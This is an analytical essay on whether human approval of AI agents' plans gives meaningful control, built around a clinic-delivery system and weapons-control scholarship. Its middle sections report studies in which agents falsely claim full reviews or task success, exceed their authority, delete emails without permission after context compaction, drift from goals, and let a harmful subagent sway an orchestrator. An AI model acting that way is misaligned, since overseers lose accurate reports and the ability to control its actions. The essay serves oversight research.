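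If nobody can watch a system as it runs, people have to set its limits in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* quotes a 2025 expert seminar that called for research on such limits, because real-time oversight of highly autonomous systems "may be infeasible". For weapons, though, Defina insisted that earlier human input can't substitute for control at the point of use. On that view, a coordinator's approval counts as control over a van if it leaves in five minutes, but looks more like earlier input if it leaves in six hours.

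### Where plan approval falls on Sharkey's scale

Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machines:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
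4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey considers level 1 ideal and level 2 potentially acceptable if the person really deliberates. The other three are unacceptable.

Plan approval is at level 3 because the orchestrator selects a plan and the coordinator must approve it. If the orchestrator offered three different plans, it would be at level 2, although Sharkey warns that people tend to accept the top item in a ranked list. If a plan went ahead unless the coordinator objected within ten minutes, it would be at level 4. The same system can also be at different levels for different decisions. A person sets the clinic system's goal, which is level 1, but after approval the messaging service may choose its own words without anyone checking them, which is level 5.

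Sharkey's objection to level 3 is psychological. People have a fast, automatic way of reasoning and a slower, deliberate one. When they reason automatically, they accept suggestions readily, suppress doubt and ignore evidence that isn't in view. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle looks like a hostile target until someone looks around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. Sharkey also cites an experiment in which people supervising missiles at level 3 became less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong.

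This objection applies to plans too, perhaps especially well. A delivery plan lists the clinics that will get a van. If it leaves out a clinic, the coordinator may have no line to question, and could check all 40 actions, find each one reasonable, and never think about the missing clinic.

Level 3 may still be acceptable for some plans. Sharkey was judging decisions to kill, and an unnecessary van trip is a much smaller mistake. Sharkey also requires full awareness of the situation, which Horowitz and Scharre rejected as too strict for weapons. It would be too strict for deliveries as well, since no human dispatcher has ever had full awareness. But on Sharkey's scale, having a person approve every plan is a middling form of control, even before considering how carefully the person reads.

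### Three jobs for the person in control

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single level of human control suits all weapons. They start with three roles a human controller has to fill and ask which level would preserve all three in each case.

As a *fail-safe actor*, the person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this role would remain useful even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers overall, because machines make different mistakes. Image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a person would hardly make. Similarly, a coordinator might spot an order for 4,000 thermometers for a clinic with two nurses. Plan approval lets the coordinator catch such an error if it is in the plan and they read that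 line. It doesn't help with errors the services make later.

As an *accountability attractor*, the person meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks international law. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a definition of control from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A person controls whether an outcome *x* occurs if there is an order they can give such that:

- if they gave the order, *x* would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
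- if they did not give it, *x* would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

A coordinator who approves "deliver dressings to clinic 14 at eleven" has roughly this kind of control over the delivery. For "warn the clinics about the delay", the first condition may fail, because the same approval could lead to different messages. The second condition is harder to meet for postponed deliveries. If the coordinator rejects a plan that postpones the delivery to clinic 14, and the orchestrator's next plan postpones it too, the outcome didn't depend much on the rejection.

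This role matters less in civilian work, where a patient's family may want compensation more than a criminal trial. Amoroso and Tamburrini say state payments can't replace the punishment of war criminals, but a supplier's insurance might be enough for many late deliveries.

The third role is *moral agency enactor*. The person ensures that machines don't decide matters affecting the life, physical integrity or property of people in a conflict. We can't apply this literally to offices, because every purchase affects somebody's property. But the choice of which clinic goes short of medicine can affect people's health, and the coordinator makes that choice only if they recognise it as one. A line reading "Clinic 14: Thursday" doesn't make it obvious that another clinic could have waited instead.

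Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 by default and allow lower levels only where states agree on an exception. These exceptions, which they call *bridge rules*, are "if–then" statements about a weapon's task, its surroundings and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against incoming objects and operates in a sufficiently structured environment, then a person may supervise it with a power of veto. A similar rule for the clinics might be that if an order is for ordinary dressings and the wholesaler accepts cancellations until the evening, then the system may place it unless the coordinator objects.

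They also accept level 3 for some attacks on targets that people chose earlier, during planning. The operator then only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. This exception would suit a weekly delivery route that a person designed and the system repeats, but it is a poor fit for replanning, because the system replans only when something has changed and the coordinator is seeing the new arrangement for the first time. If we applied their default rule unchanged, the orchestrator would have to offer the coordinator alternatives after each delay.

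When applied to weapons, their proposal also has the benefit of limiting the pace of attacks to the speed at which people can think. Plan approval limits only the pace of plans in this way, so once a person approves a plan of 400 actions, the services can carry them out at any speed.

### Decision support at the gate, autonomy between gates

The ICRC treats decision-support systems, which advise a person, separately from weapons that select their own targets. Plan approval seems to combine the two. At the approval step, or *gate*, the orchestrator recommends a plan and the coordinator decides whether to approve it, as with decision support. After the gate, the system acts without further human intervention and may choose some of what it acts on. In that respect it resembles an autonomous weapon after activation.

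The degree of resemblance depends on what the plan leaves open. Amoroso and Tamburrini compare two uses of missiles that need no guidance after launch. When a commander fires several at a specific line of enemy tanks, they count this as level 1 because a person identified the targets, even if the missiles coordinate to avoid hitting the same tank. When an operator marks out a "kill box" and a missile searches for targets inside it, they think the missile selects the targets. Britain's Royal Air Force had its Brimstone missile modified in 2007 so that people could select targets, because the earlier version's autonomous mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

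A plan that lists every order and stop is like the line of tanks, while an instruction such as "Keep the rural clinics stocked until Friday" is more like the kill box. Many plans will contain some of each. An instruction to replace any unavailable item with the nearest equivalent is also like a weapon's target profile. The coordinator may have bandages in mind, but it could also match a medicine that comes in a different strength.

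A manager who approves a plan also leaves the details to staff, but a member of staff who notices that the medicine is the wrong strength can ask about it, and can be held responsible for choosing not to. The clinic system keeps a little of this check, because its vans have human drivers who might notice a problem at the door. A service that sends orders directly to a wholesaler has no such person in between.

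If the comparison is right, the system needs two kinds of safeguard. During each approval, the coordinator needs enough time and information to question the recommendation. Between approvals, the system needs something like the ICRC's limits on what it may act on, for how long and on what scale. A developer who classifies the whole system as decision support because a person approves every plan might provide for the review but forget the limits.

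### Controlled systems can still pursue goals

Drexler hoped that people could build capable AI from services without creating a single agent that pursues its own goals. Requiring a person to approve each plan before the system acts does not guarantee this, because a system can have goals and still be under human control, as an employee can under close supervision. A lack of goals does not ensure control either. A landmine pursues no goals, but it may be under nobody's control once someone has laid it and left.

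The standards for meaningful human control concern the relation between people and what a machine does. Article 36 objected to calling weapons "agents" because only people have legal duties. That objection is compatible with a machine's behaviour being organised around a goal.

Suppose the coordinator rejects a plan because it postpones clinic 14. The next plan serves clinic 14 and postpones clinic 17. When the coordinator rejects that one too, the orchestrator proposes half a delivery to each clinic on a day when the vans would otherwise have spare room. Every version keeps the vans full. Nobody gave the system that goal, but the pattern might result from the way the routing service's cost estimates feed into the orchestrator's choices. No plan went ahead without the coordinator's agreement, so in that sense the coordinator controlled every plan, but the system still behaved as though it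 had been given that goal.

Rejecting plans can limit how far a system gets with such a goal, but it doesn't remove the goal. The Singapore report on agents covers those that malfunction, or that people misuse or compromise, but explicitly excludes those that work exactly as engineered and effectively pursue misaligned goals. To find out whether the clinic system has a goal of its own, the coordinator would have to compare many plans, including the rejected ones, and look for what stays the same.

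## Does approving every plan make the system follow human reasons?

We have to treat the orchestrator, its services and the coordinator as one system to test whether plan approval meets the tracking condition. The test is whether that system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons or facts changed.

### When a veto is enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their conditionals for a machine that reports children or wolves. For a plan that the orchestrator has just proposed, the equivalent would be:

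1. If the coordinator had a good enough reason against this plan, the system would not carry it out.
2. If the coordinator had no such reason, the system would carry it out.

A coordinator who approves everything unread satisfies the second conditional and fails the first. One who rejects everything does the opposite.

Suppose a plan sends vaccines to clinic 9, and the coordinator has just heard by phone that the clinic's refrigerator is broken. The coordinator rejects the plan and stops the vans from leaving, but would have approved it if the refrigerator had been working. The approval step makes the behaviour of the whole system depend on the refrigerator, even though no machine in it has any record of the fault.

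The veto works here because the delivery appears in the plan, the coordinator spots the line within three minutes, and spoiled vaccines are serious enough to justify delaying everything else. The coordinator might have missed the problem if the plan had said only "restock the northern clinics", and the vans would already have been on the road if the phone call had come ten minutes after approval.

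The coordinator also needs a strong reason to reject a plan, because rejecting it delays the other 39 actions. A coordinator who would merely prefer clinic 9 to get its bandages in the morning will probably approve the plan anyway. Someone could mildly object to every plan for a week and never have enough reason to reject one.

A log of approvals can't show whether the first conditional holds. Thirty approvals and no rejections might come from a coordinator who read each plan carefully and agreed, or from one who would have approved anything. To distinguish the two, we'd need to know how the coordinator responds to a bad plan, just as a tester needs a picture of a husky in snow to find out whether an image classifier is detecting wolves or only snow.

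### The plan nobody proposed

Vetoing a bad plan doesn't produce a better one. Suppose a hospital van passes clinic 14 every afternoon and could carry the clinic's delivery. The coordinator would prefer this to any postponement, but the routing service has no data on the hospital's vans, so the orchestrator never suggests it.

Let *P* be the set of plans the orchestrator would propose in this situation, and *A* the set the coordinator would accept. However often the coordinator says no, the system ends up with a plan that belongs to both sets, or with no new plan at all. The hospital van is in *A* but not in *P*. So approval does not secure a third conditional, which seems just as important as the other two:

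3. If the coordinator had more reason to carry out some other plan, the system would carry out that plan.

Waiting for a better plan also takes time. If the orchestrator takes ten minutes to draw up each new plan and the coordinator takes three to read it, four rejections use up 52 of the 80 minutes between replans. A coordinator under that pressure will tend to accept the first tolerable plan, so the order in which the orchestrator proposes plans can determine which one is adopted.

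The clinic coordinator can edit plans as well as reject them, so they could add the hospital van. But they would have to think of it, check that the hospital agrees and adjust the other stops, all while the vans wait.

### Facts that arrive through the system

Most reasons for rejecting a plan depend on facts, and apart from the occasional phone call, the coordinator gets those facts from the system itself. The services report to the orchestrator, which selects what the coordinator sees. For example, the coordinator's beliefs track deliveries only if the screen would not show a box as delivered to clinic 14 when it had not arrived.

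Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a similar conditional. They asked 12 AI models to review sets of files, such as the code for a payments service, and to describe what they had covered. The researchers compared each report with a record of which files the model had opened, and counted a file as covered if the model saw even one line unique to it.

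In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file completely. It still claimed a full review in 409 of those runs, and in another 213 it didn't mention the gap. So the conditional "if the agent had not opened every file, it would not say that it had" failed in more than half of the runs that tested it. The false claims also hid defects. Agents that made them missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that looked at every file.

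Systems made up of several agents don't seem to avoid this. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to delegate work to subagents or forbade it. Agents that delegated covered more files, but when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

These rates shouldn't be applied directly to delivery vans. The researchers chose large, awkward sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false reports. A barcode scan at a clinic's door is also better evidence than an agent's description of its own work. But if the messaging service reports that clinic 14 "has been informed" when it has only sent an email, the coordinator can't tell that from the plan.

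Two other studies found the same problem in different settings. *AppWorld* is a test in which agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps, and a database shows whether they succeeded. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents that signalled when they were done reported success in 75.8% of the tasks they failed. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents with working email accounts and file systems. Several times, agents said they had finished a task when the state of the system showed that they had not.

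An orchestrator can also respond to the wrong feature, like the program that looked for snow. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four subagents to consult, one of which had a harmful goal. When the researchers swapped the labels saying which subagents came from the orchestrator's own model family, without changing the models themselves, the orchestrator became nearly three times as likely to obtain the harmful answer. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents, a safer answer was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%.

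Mao and colleagues staged attacks, and the clinic system's services have fixed jobs, so its orchestrator has fewer chances to trust the wrong one. The result still matters for approval, because if the orchestrator received two conflicting forecasts and adopted the worse one, the coordinator would see a plan built on that forecast with no sign of the disagreement.

Approval therefore makes the system respond to the coordinator's beliefs. It responds to the facts only as far as those beliefs do, and they depend largely on the machines whose plans the coordinator is supposed to check.

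### Thirty sensible plans

Thirty plans that each postpone one rural delivery can add up to a failure over a week, even if every report is accurate and the coordinator reads every line.

Suppose each delay uses up an hour of van time. A trip to a rural clinic takes an hour and a stop in town takes 15 minutes, so the orchestrator can recover the hour by postponing either one rural delivery or four town deliveries. It postpones the rural one because this inconveniences one clinic instead of four. The coordinator thinks this is sensible and approves the plan.

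The same thing happens in all 30 plans, so by Friday the postponements average 1.5 for each of the 20 rural clinics and none for the other 40. Some rural clinics may have had many more, since the orchestrator could choose the same remote clinic five times without departing from its reasoning. Every plan passed, but if the agency that runs the service has a duty to supply all its clinics equally, the week as a whole breaches that duty.

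Equal treatment was possible, but it had a price:

| What the 30 plans postpone | Rural deliveries postponed | Town deliveries postponed | Average per rural clinic | Average per town clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rural delivery in every plan | 30 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| One rural delivery in 20 plans, four town deliveries in 10 plans | 20 | 40 | 1 | 1 |

Sharing the delays equally would have raised the total number of postponements from 30 to 60. An agency could reasonably prefer either row, or something in between, but nobody asked the coordinator to make that choice. For each plan, the coordinator only had to decide whether to postpone one delivery or four, which was a much easier question and had the same answer every time.

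If the agency abolished the duty of equal supply, the orchestrator would propose the same 30 plans, and the coordinator would approve them for the same reasons. The duty makes no difference to what the system does, so the system doesn't track it. The duty is a distal reason, remote from any single delivery, and approving plans one by one makes the system respond mainly to proximal reasons.

A coordinator who kept a tally could change this. A third of the clinics are rural, so if postponements were random, one rural postponement would be unremarkable. Six in a row would have a probability of (1/3)⁶, or one in 729, and 30 in a row about one in 200 trillion. Anyone who counted would find the pattern fairly obvious by Monday evening. But each approval request covers one plan, and no single plan shows the pattern.

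Kevin Baum and colleagues describe a similar case in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. The head of a research group has an AI secretary that declines some meetings on its own. It has a good reason for each refusal, such as a taken slot, an unfamiliar person or a marginal topic. Over a week, the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have booked the slots. The head of the group cares a great deal about mentoring and would be unhappy to learn of this pattern, but couldn't see it from any single refusal.

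The secretary acts without asking, but the clinic example suggests that having a person approve each refusal would not solve the problem, since the coordinator approves everything and gets the same kind of result. In the other secretary example, the secretary forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each time for a plausible reason, until more people have it than the group's confidentiality rule allows. The problem in that case is the total number of recipients, while for the students and the rural clinics it is who bears the burden.

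Fairness researchers have met this problem before. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026), a study of AI agents that jointly assess job applicants, cites earlier work showing that a process can be unfair even if each of its stages is fair. Its experiments also show that balanced final outcomes can hide unequal treatment along the way. Similarly, the clinics' weekly totals would look fine if rural and town clinics received equal numbers of deliveries, even if the rural deliveries always came late.

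*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal, is hard to detect because it emerges from actions that are plausible one at a time. The rural postponements were also plausible one at a time, but the orchestrator applied the same reasoning to the thirtieth plan as to the first, so a monitor that looked for changes in its behaviour would find none.

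### Can the coordinator just explain?

One reply is that this underestimates what approvers can do. A coordinator who notices the pattern on Monday evening could edit Tuesday's first plan to restore a rural delivery and add the comment, "Don't keep postponing rural clinics. Share the delays." The comment would give the orchestrator the distal reason in words. If the orchestrator followed it for the rest of the week, the system would track the duty of equal supply much better than if the coordinator could only veto plans.

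Recent evidence on whether agents keep to their main goal is encouraging. *Technical Report* (2025), an early study of goal drift, found that all the agents it tested drifted to some degree over long tasks under pressure. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), newer agents built browser games over several hours and around a thousand model calls, and kept to the goal 96% to 100% of the time. When they strayed, they departed from their original plan or broke a rule about how to work. One model's adherence to its plan fell to 91.4% in the last quarter of large tasks, mostly because it was doing extra work approved after it wrote the plan.

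So on Friday the orchestrator will probably still have the goal of keeping the clinics supplied. But the coordinator's comment limits *how* the orchestrator may pursue that goal, and agents are worse at retaining such limits.

The main reason is *compaction*. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task approaches the limit, the software replaces the history with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied sessions between programmers and coding agents. The summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. An agent can often tell from its files what it was building, but a prohibition may appear only in the conversation.

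In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to wait for permission before deleting any. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without permission before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced this to 13. In a wider set of tests, compaction summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average, though results varied greatly between models. Storing the instructions separately from the summary raised the figure to over 90%.

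This has also happened outside the laboratory. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison). Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent deleted the inbox anyway. Yue explained that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction to wait for her approval. The clinic system is safer in this respect if its software enforces the pause before each plan, but a comment typed into Tuesday's plan could be lost in the same way.

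In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of removing the limits on an agent's authority from the summary. They gave five models legitimate tasks in simulated workplaces, where an unauthorised shortcut was available but a permitted route would also work. When the summary kept the limits, no agent took an unauthorised action that had an effect. When the researchers removed them, agents did so in 87% of runs. This shows that an agent can exceed its authority while pursuing a legitimate goal. The 87% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary summaries cause trouble, because the researchers removed the limits deliberately.

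Even an instruction that survives may have little effect. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, collected corrections that programmers had given to coding agents, then checked whether six models respected them in new tasks. The results were:

| What the agent had to go on | Preferences it respected |
|---|---|
| No record of past corrections | 31.6% |
| A memory tool that retrieved past corrections | 42.5% |
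| All the corrections, written out as rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with conditions for when each applied and checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

The test was small, with 29 checks in 19 tasks. Zhou and colleagues also drew the tasks from cases where an agent had already gone against a correction, so these preferences may be unusually hard to follow. But agents sometimes repeated a rule in their own plans and then broke it. A coordinator who reads "share delays fairly between clinics" at the top of Wednesday's plan would still have to check whether the 40 actions below it follow that rule.

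The orchestrator also sees the earlier plans, which contain many rural postponements, when it draws up each new one. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 as traders in a simulated stock market. All but the oldest kept to their assigned goal for 30 rounds, despite messages urging them to abandon it. The researchers then had the newer models take over from the oldest one after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and some recognised the correct goal but failed to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Stronger models may well do better now, but the experiment gives a reason to worry that Monday's plans could influence the orchestrator more than Monday evening's comment.

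Finally, the orchestrator has to recognise when the comment applies. "Share the delays" presumably also covers sending rural clinics half-loads or older stock, although neither is a postponement. The evidence on whether models notice such cases is mixed. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) found that models reasoned well about moral problems when told which features mattered, but did much worse when they had to pick those features out of a cluttered description. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) is more encouraging. It added irrelevant details to cases and found that eight models still identified much the same features. This shows that models are hard to distract, but a model that overlooked rural clinics with or without the extra details would also count as stable.

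Explaining the reason is worth doing because it makes the system more responsive than a veto alone. But the coordinator has to notice the pattern first, and can't assume that one explanation will last. The coordinator also won't always be able to tell whether the orchestrator is ignoring the explanation or adapting sensibly to new circumstances. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes distinguishing acceptable adaptation from drift as an open challenge.

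### The coordinator's reasons, the agency's and the patients'

All this assumes that the system should follow the coordinator's reasons. The coordinator may want to clear the plan before the next phone call, the agency wants an equal supply at a reasonable cost, and patients want their medicine before they run out. The same plan usually suits everyone, but when it doesn't, the approval step lets the coordinator decide.

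In a second experiment, Menon and colleagues told agents to order the queue in a simulated emergency room so that insured patients came first, then pressured them to favour the sickest. The researchers counted treating the sickest first as drift, which makes sense for measuring whether agents follow instructions. But an agent with a perfect score would ignore what most people would consider the best reason for seeing one patient before another.

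Baum and colleagues' *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* suggests that the system should track the reasons that come with a person's role. The coordinator has a duty of equal supply because they work for the agency, whether or not they care about it that day. A wish to finish early isn't part of the role, so it doesn't count. This also answers Veluwenkamp's worry that good reasons might belong to nobody in particular. Even if everyone has some reason to want fair access to medicine, the duty to arrange these deliveries fairly falls on people with particular jobs.

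The answer works only where someone has such a role, as Baum and colleagues accept. It also doesn't determine which of the two rows in the table the agency should prefer. Patients in town do better if the delays fall on rural clinics, and rural patients do better if everyone shares the delays. A coordinator's role might settle the matter if the agency has already decided. If it hasn't, each approval favours the town without the agency having chosen to do so.

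Baum and colleagues think that people affected by a system, such as the students who lost their supervision, are entitled to demand an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the AI considered. A rural patient could demand one on Friday, and that might change the following week's plans. But on Wednesday the patient may be the only person who knows that the insulin is about to run out. Unless someone tells the coordinator before the next plan arrives, the coordinator has no reason to reject that plan.

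## Does the approver understand enough to answer for the result?

When a rural patient runs out of insulin, the coordinator is the obvious person to blame, because the log will show that they approved the plan that postponed the delivery. But approval alone doesn't meet the tracing condition, which also requires the coordinator to understand what the system can do and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

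### What the coordinator knows

The coordinator probably understands the effects of a plan better than anyone who built the system. They know which clinics treat many people with diabetes, which nurse is on leave, and how long a village can wait for dressings. They probably know much less about what the system can do. They may not know how often the forecasts are wrong, what the purchasing service does when a wholesaler runs out of something, or how the messaging service turns "Warn the clinics about the delay" into an email.

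A person can understand a system in this sense without knowing how its AI model works. Saxon's list for generals consists mostly of practical questions, and a coordinator could ask similar ones. These might include which clinics' forecasts tend to be wrong, how late a wholesaler will accept a cancellation, and whether anyone can recall a van. With good answers, the coordinator could predict fairly well what an approved plan would lead to.

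An approver may have no good way to know what an agent will do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance, and testing long sequences thoroughly costs too much for most organisations. The paper concludes that people have to judge an agent's work while it runs, but that is also difficult. Many tools display the agent's reasoning, yet in *Let the Agent Do It?* several software practitioners told interviewers that they didn't always read it closely, because it took too long or there was too much of it. A clinic coordinator would probably be less inclined to read it than they were.

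### How a composed system divides the knowledge

If one company had written the whole clinic system, someone there might understand all of it, but in a composed system that understanding may be split among at least four groups.

| Who | What they are likely to know | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the AI model behaves in tests | What customers have connected it to |
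| Service providers | What their own service does | How other services use its output |
| Integrator, who connects the services | How information passes between services | What the clinics need |
| Approver | What the clinics need | What happens between the plan and the result |

The first gap is larger than it may seem. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), model providers have limited visibility into how their customers build agents. Anthropic analysed nearly a million actions that agents took through its developer interface, but could not reliably tell which actions belonged to the same piece of work. It also couldn't see whether a customer had someone checking the results later.

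An integrator can't always rely on what a provider writes about a service. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside services. No central authority verifies that a tool's name and description fully describe its effects, as Yan points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Yan had an AI model classify ten ambiguous tools from their descriptions, ten times each. For five of the ten, the model's answers about what the tool could do varied between runs.

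Suppose clinic 14's internet connection fails, so it sends no stock report. The forecasting service treats a missing report as zero use, as its provider's documentation explains. The purchasing service sensibly orders nothing for a clinic that uses nothing. The integrator tested the two services together, but only with complete reports. The next plan contains no order for clinic 14, so the coordinator sees no line to question and approves it. Nobody understood what the services would do together, although each worked as its maker described.

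Responsibility might still trace to the integrator, who could have tested how the system handles missing reports and so was in a position to understand it. But the integrator may have assumed the coordinator would catch anything important, while the coordinator assumed the integrator had tested the system. The programmers and commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example divided knowledge and responsibility in much the same way. An approval step could make the division worse, because it gives everyone who built the system a reason to think somebody else has the final responsibility.

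### Can others rightly blame the coordinator?

The second clause looks easier to meet. A coordinator who approves 30 plans a week in their own name presumably knows that people will come to them when something goes wrong.

However, the clause concerns *legitimate* moral reactions, and a person can expect blame without deserving it. If the coordinator had no realistic chance of foreseeing an outcome, a patient who blames them for it is mistaken, and the coordinator is right to reject the blame. So an approver who fails the first clause for some effect of the system will usually fail the second for that effect too.

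The approver's options matter as well as their information. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a philosophical example in which a captain orders Jim to choose one prisoner for execution and threatens to execute them all if Jim refuses. Frances Kamm argues that responsibility traces back to the captain, who set up the choice. A coordinator who has to postpone a rural delivery or leave every van idle is in a much milder version of Jim's position. The developer, unlike the captain, meant no harm, but set up the choice by making the system offer one plan at a time while the vans wait. The developer may therefore have had more influence over the result than the coordinator who accepted the plan.

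### The moral crumple zone

People may blame the coordinator anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for an accident can fall on a human operator who had little control over the automated system. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator takes the blame and protects the technology and its makers.

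One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only whether the system had sent the command to close the valve. The operators thought the valve was shut, took steps that made the accident worse, and received much of the blame. The messaging service's report that a clinic "has been informed" is the same sort of signal.

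An approval step can create a moral crumple zone even if nobody intends it to. The coordinator is the last person to see each plan, and the companies behind the system can all say that a human approved it. But a coordinator who knew that clinic 9's refrigerator had broken, saw that the plan sent vaccines there and approved it anyway had real control and still deserves the blame.

### The case for having a signature

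A defender of approval could say that a signature is useful even if the signer isn't at fault. It gives the patient's family one person who owes them an explanation, whereas several companies might refer them to each other. People accept such roles elsewhere, as when a government minister answers to parliament for an official's error. Having to answer for the result may also make the signer more careful, as Roff and Moyes argued.

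In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum and colleagues defend "strict moral answerability", the related idea that a person can owe others an answer whether or not they are at fault. The coordinator could therefore owe the family an explanation without deserving blame or punishment.

But Baum and colleagues base this duty on the person's earlier opportunity to take precautions. Whoever chose the clinic system and set its limits had more of that opportunity than a coordinator who first sees each plan three minutes before it runs. The argument supports having a named person who must answer for the result, but that person needn't be the one who approves the plans.

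### How well do people check AI plans?

Whether it's fair to expect the coordinator to catch faults depends partly on whether people can. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven made this point about drivers who supervise automated cars, and asked designers to gather psychological evidence about what those drivers can do. Similar evidence now exists for people who supervise AI agents, although most of it comes from programmers and paid volunteers.

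The clinic plans are long by current standards, with the coordinator approving 40 actions at once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use, which found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju report one of the experiments closest to plan approval. They had 248 people use an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or booking a flight. The assistant's initial plan was flawed for three of the tasks. About half the participants could edit the plans, and the rest had to use them as they were. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

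Those who couldn't edit hardly distinguished good plans from bad. Depending on the task and the group, between 81% and 97% of them trusted the sound plans, and between 79% and 97% trusted the flawed ones.

Some of this trust was reasonable, because a flawed plan could still work. One led to the correct result 78% of the time when the assistant carried it out automatically. But the plan for exchanging currency put two transactions into one step, so the assistant always missed one of them. Between 80% and 89% of the people who couldn't edit that plan trusted it.

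Being able to edit the plans didn't help much. The currency task succeeded in 10% to 13% of cases instead of never, but participants made the three sound plans slightly worse on average. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, an old model. A current system would probably write better plans, which might make the remaining faults harder to notice.

A person who approves a plan can still miss mistakes made while carrying it out. In the travel task, the plan was correct, but the assistant often picked an unsuitable itinerary when executing it. The task succeeded in 22% to 23% of cases when participants checked each step as it happened, and in 3% to 6% when they didn't.

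Perhaps approvers would do better if the software made them think first. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind part of the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

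People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, but only their difference from the "what if" group was statistically significant. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the task and participants' traits, people who looked for assumptions judged plans *less* accurately than people who did neither exercise. An agency therefore couldn't safely rely on a question about assumptions to help its coordinator.

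People seem to manage better with single, clearly described actions. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and took about eight seconds per decision. Four in five refused to let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it phone the airport unasked.

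A second group in Yan's experiment let an AI model approve some of the actions, and blocked 53.9% of the excessive ones. A third group wrote rules in advance and blocked 39.6%. Most of the rules required the agent to ask for approval each time, and people approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. Yet the people who wrote rules felt about as much in control as everyone else.

Confidence can be misleading too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that passed the automatic checks. Participants all knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they resolved just 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five.

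Knowing the subject helped. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they noticed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The clinic coordinator knows the subject but has only three minutes.

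### What happens after the hundredth plan

The coordinator will approve about 1,500 plans in a year of 50 weeks, so how carefully they read the first few isn't very important.

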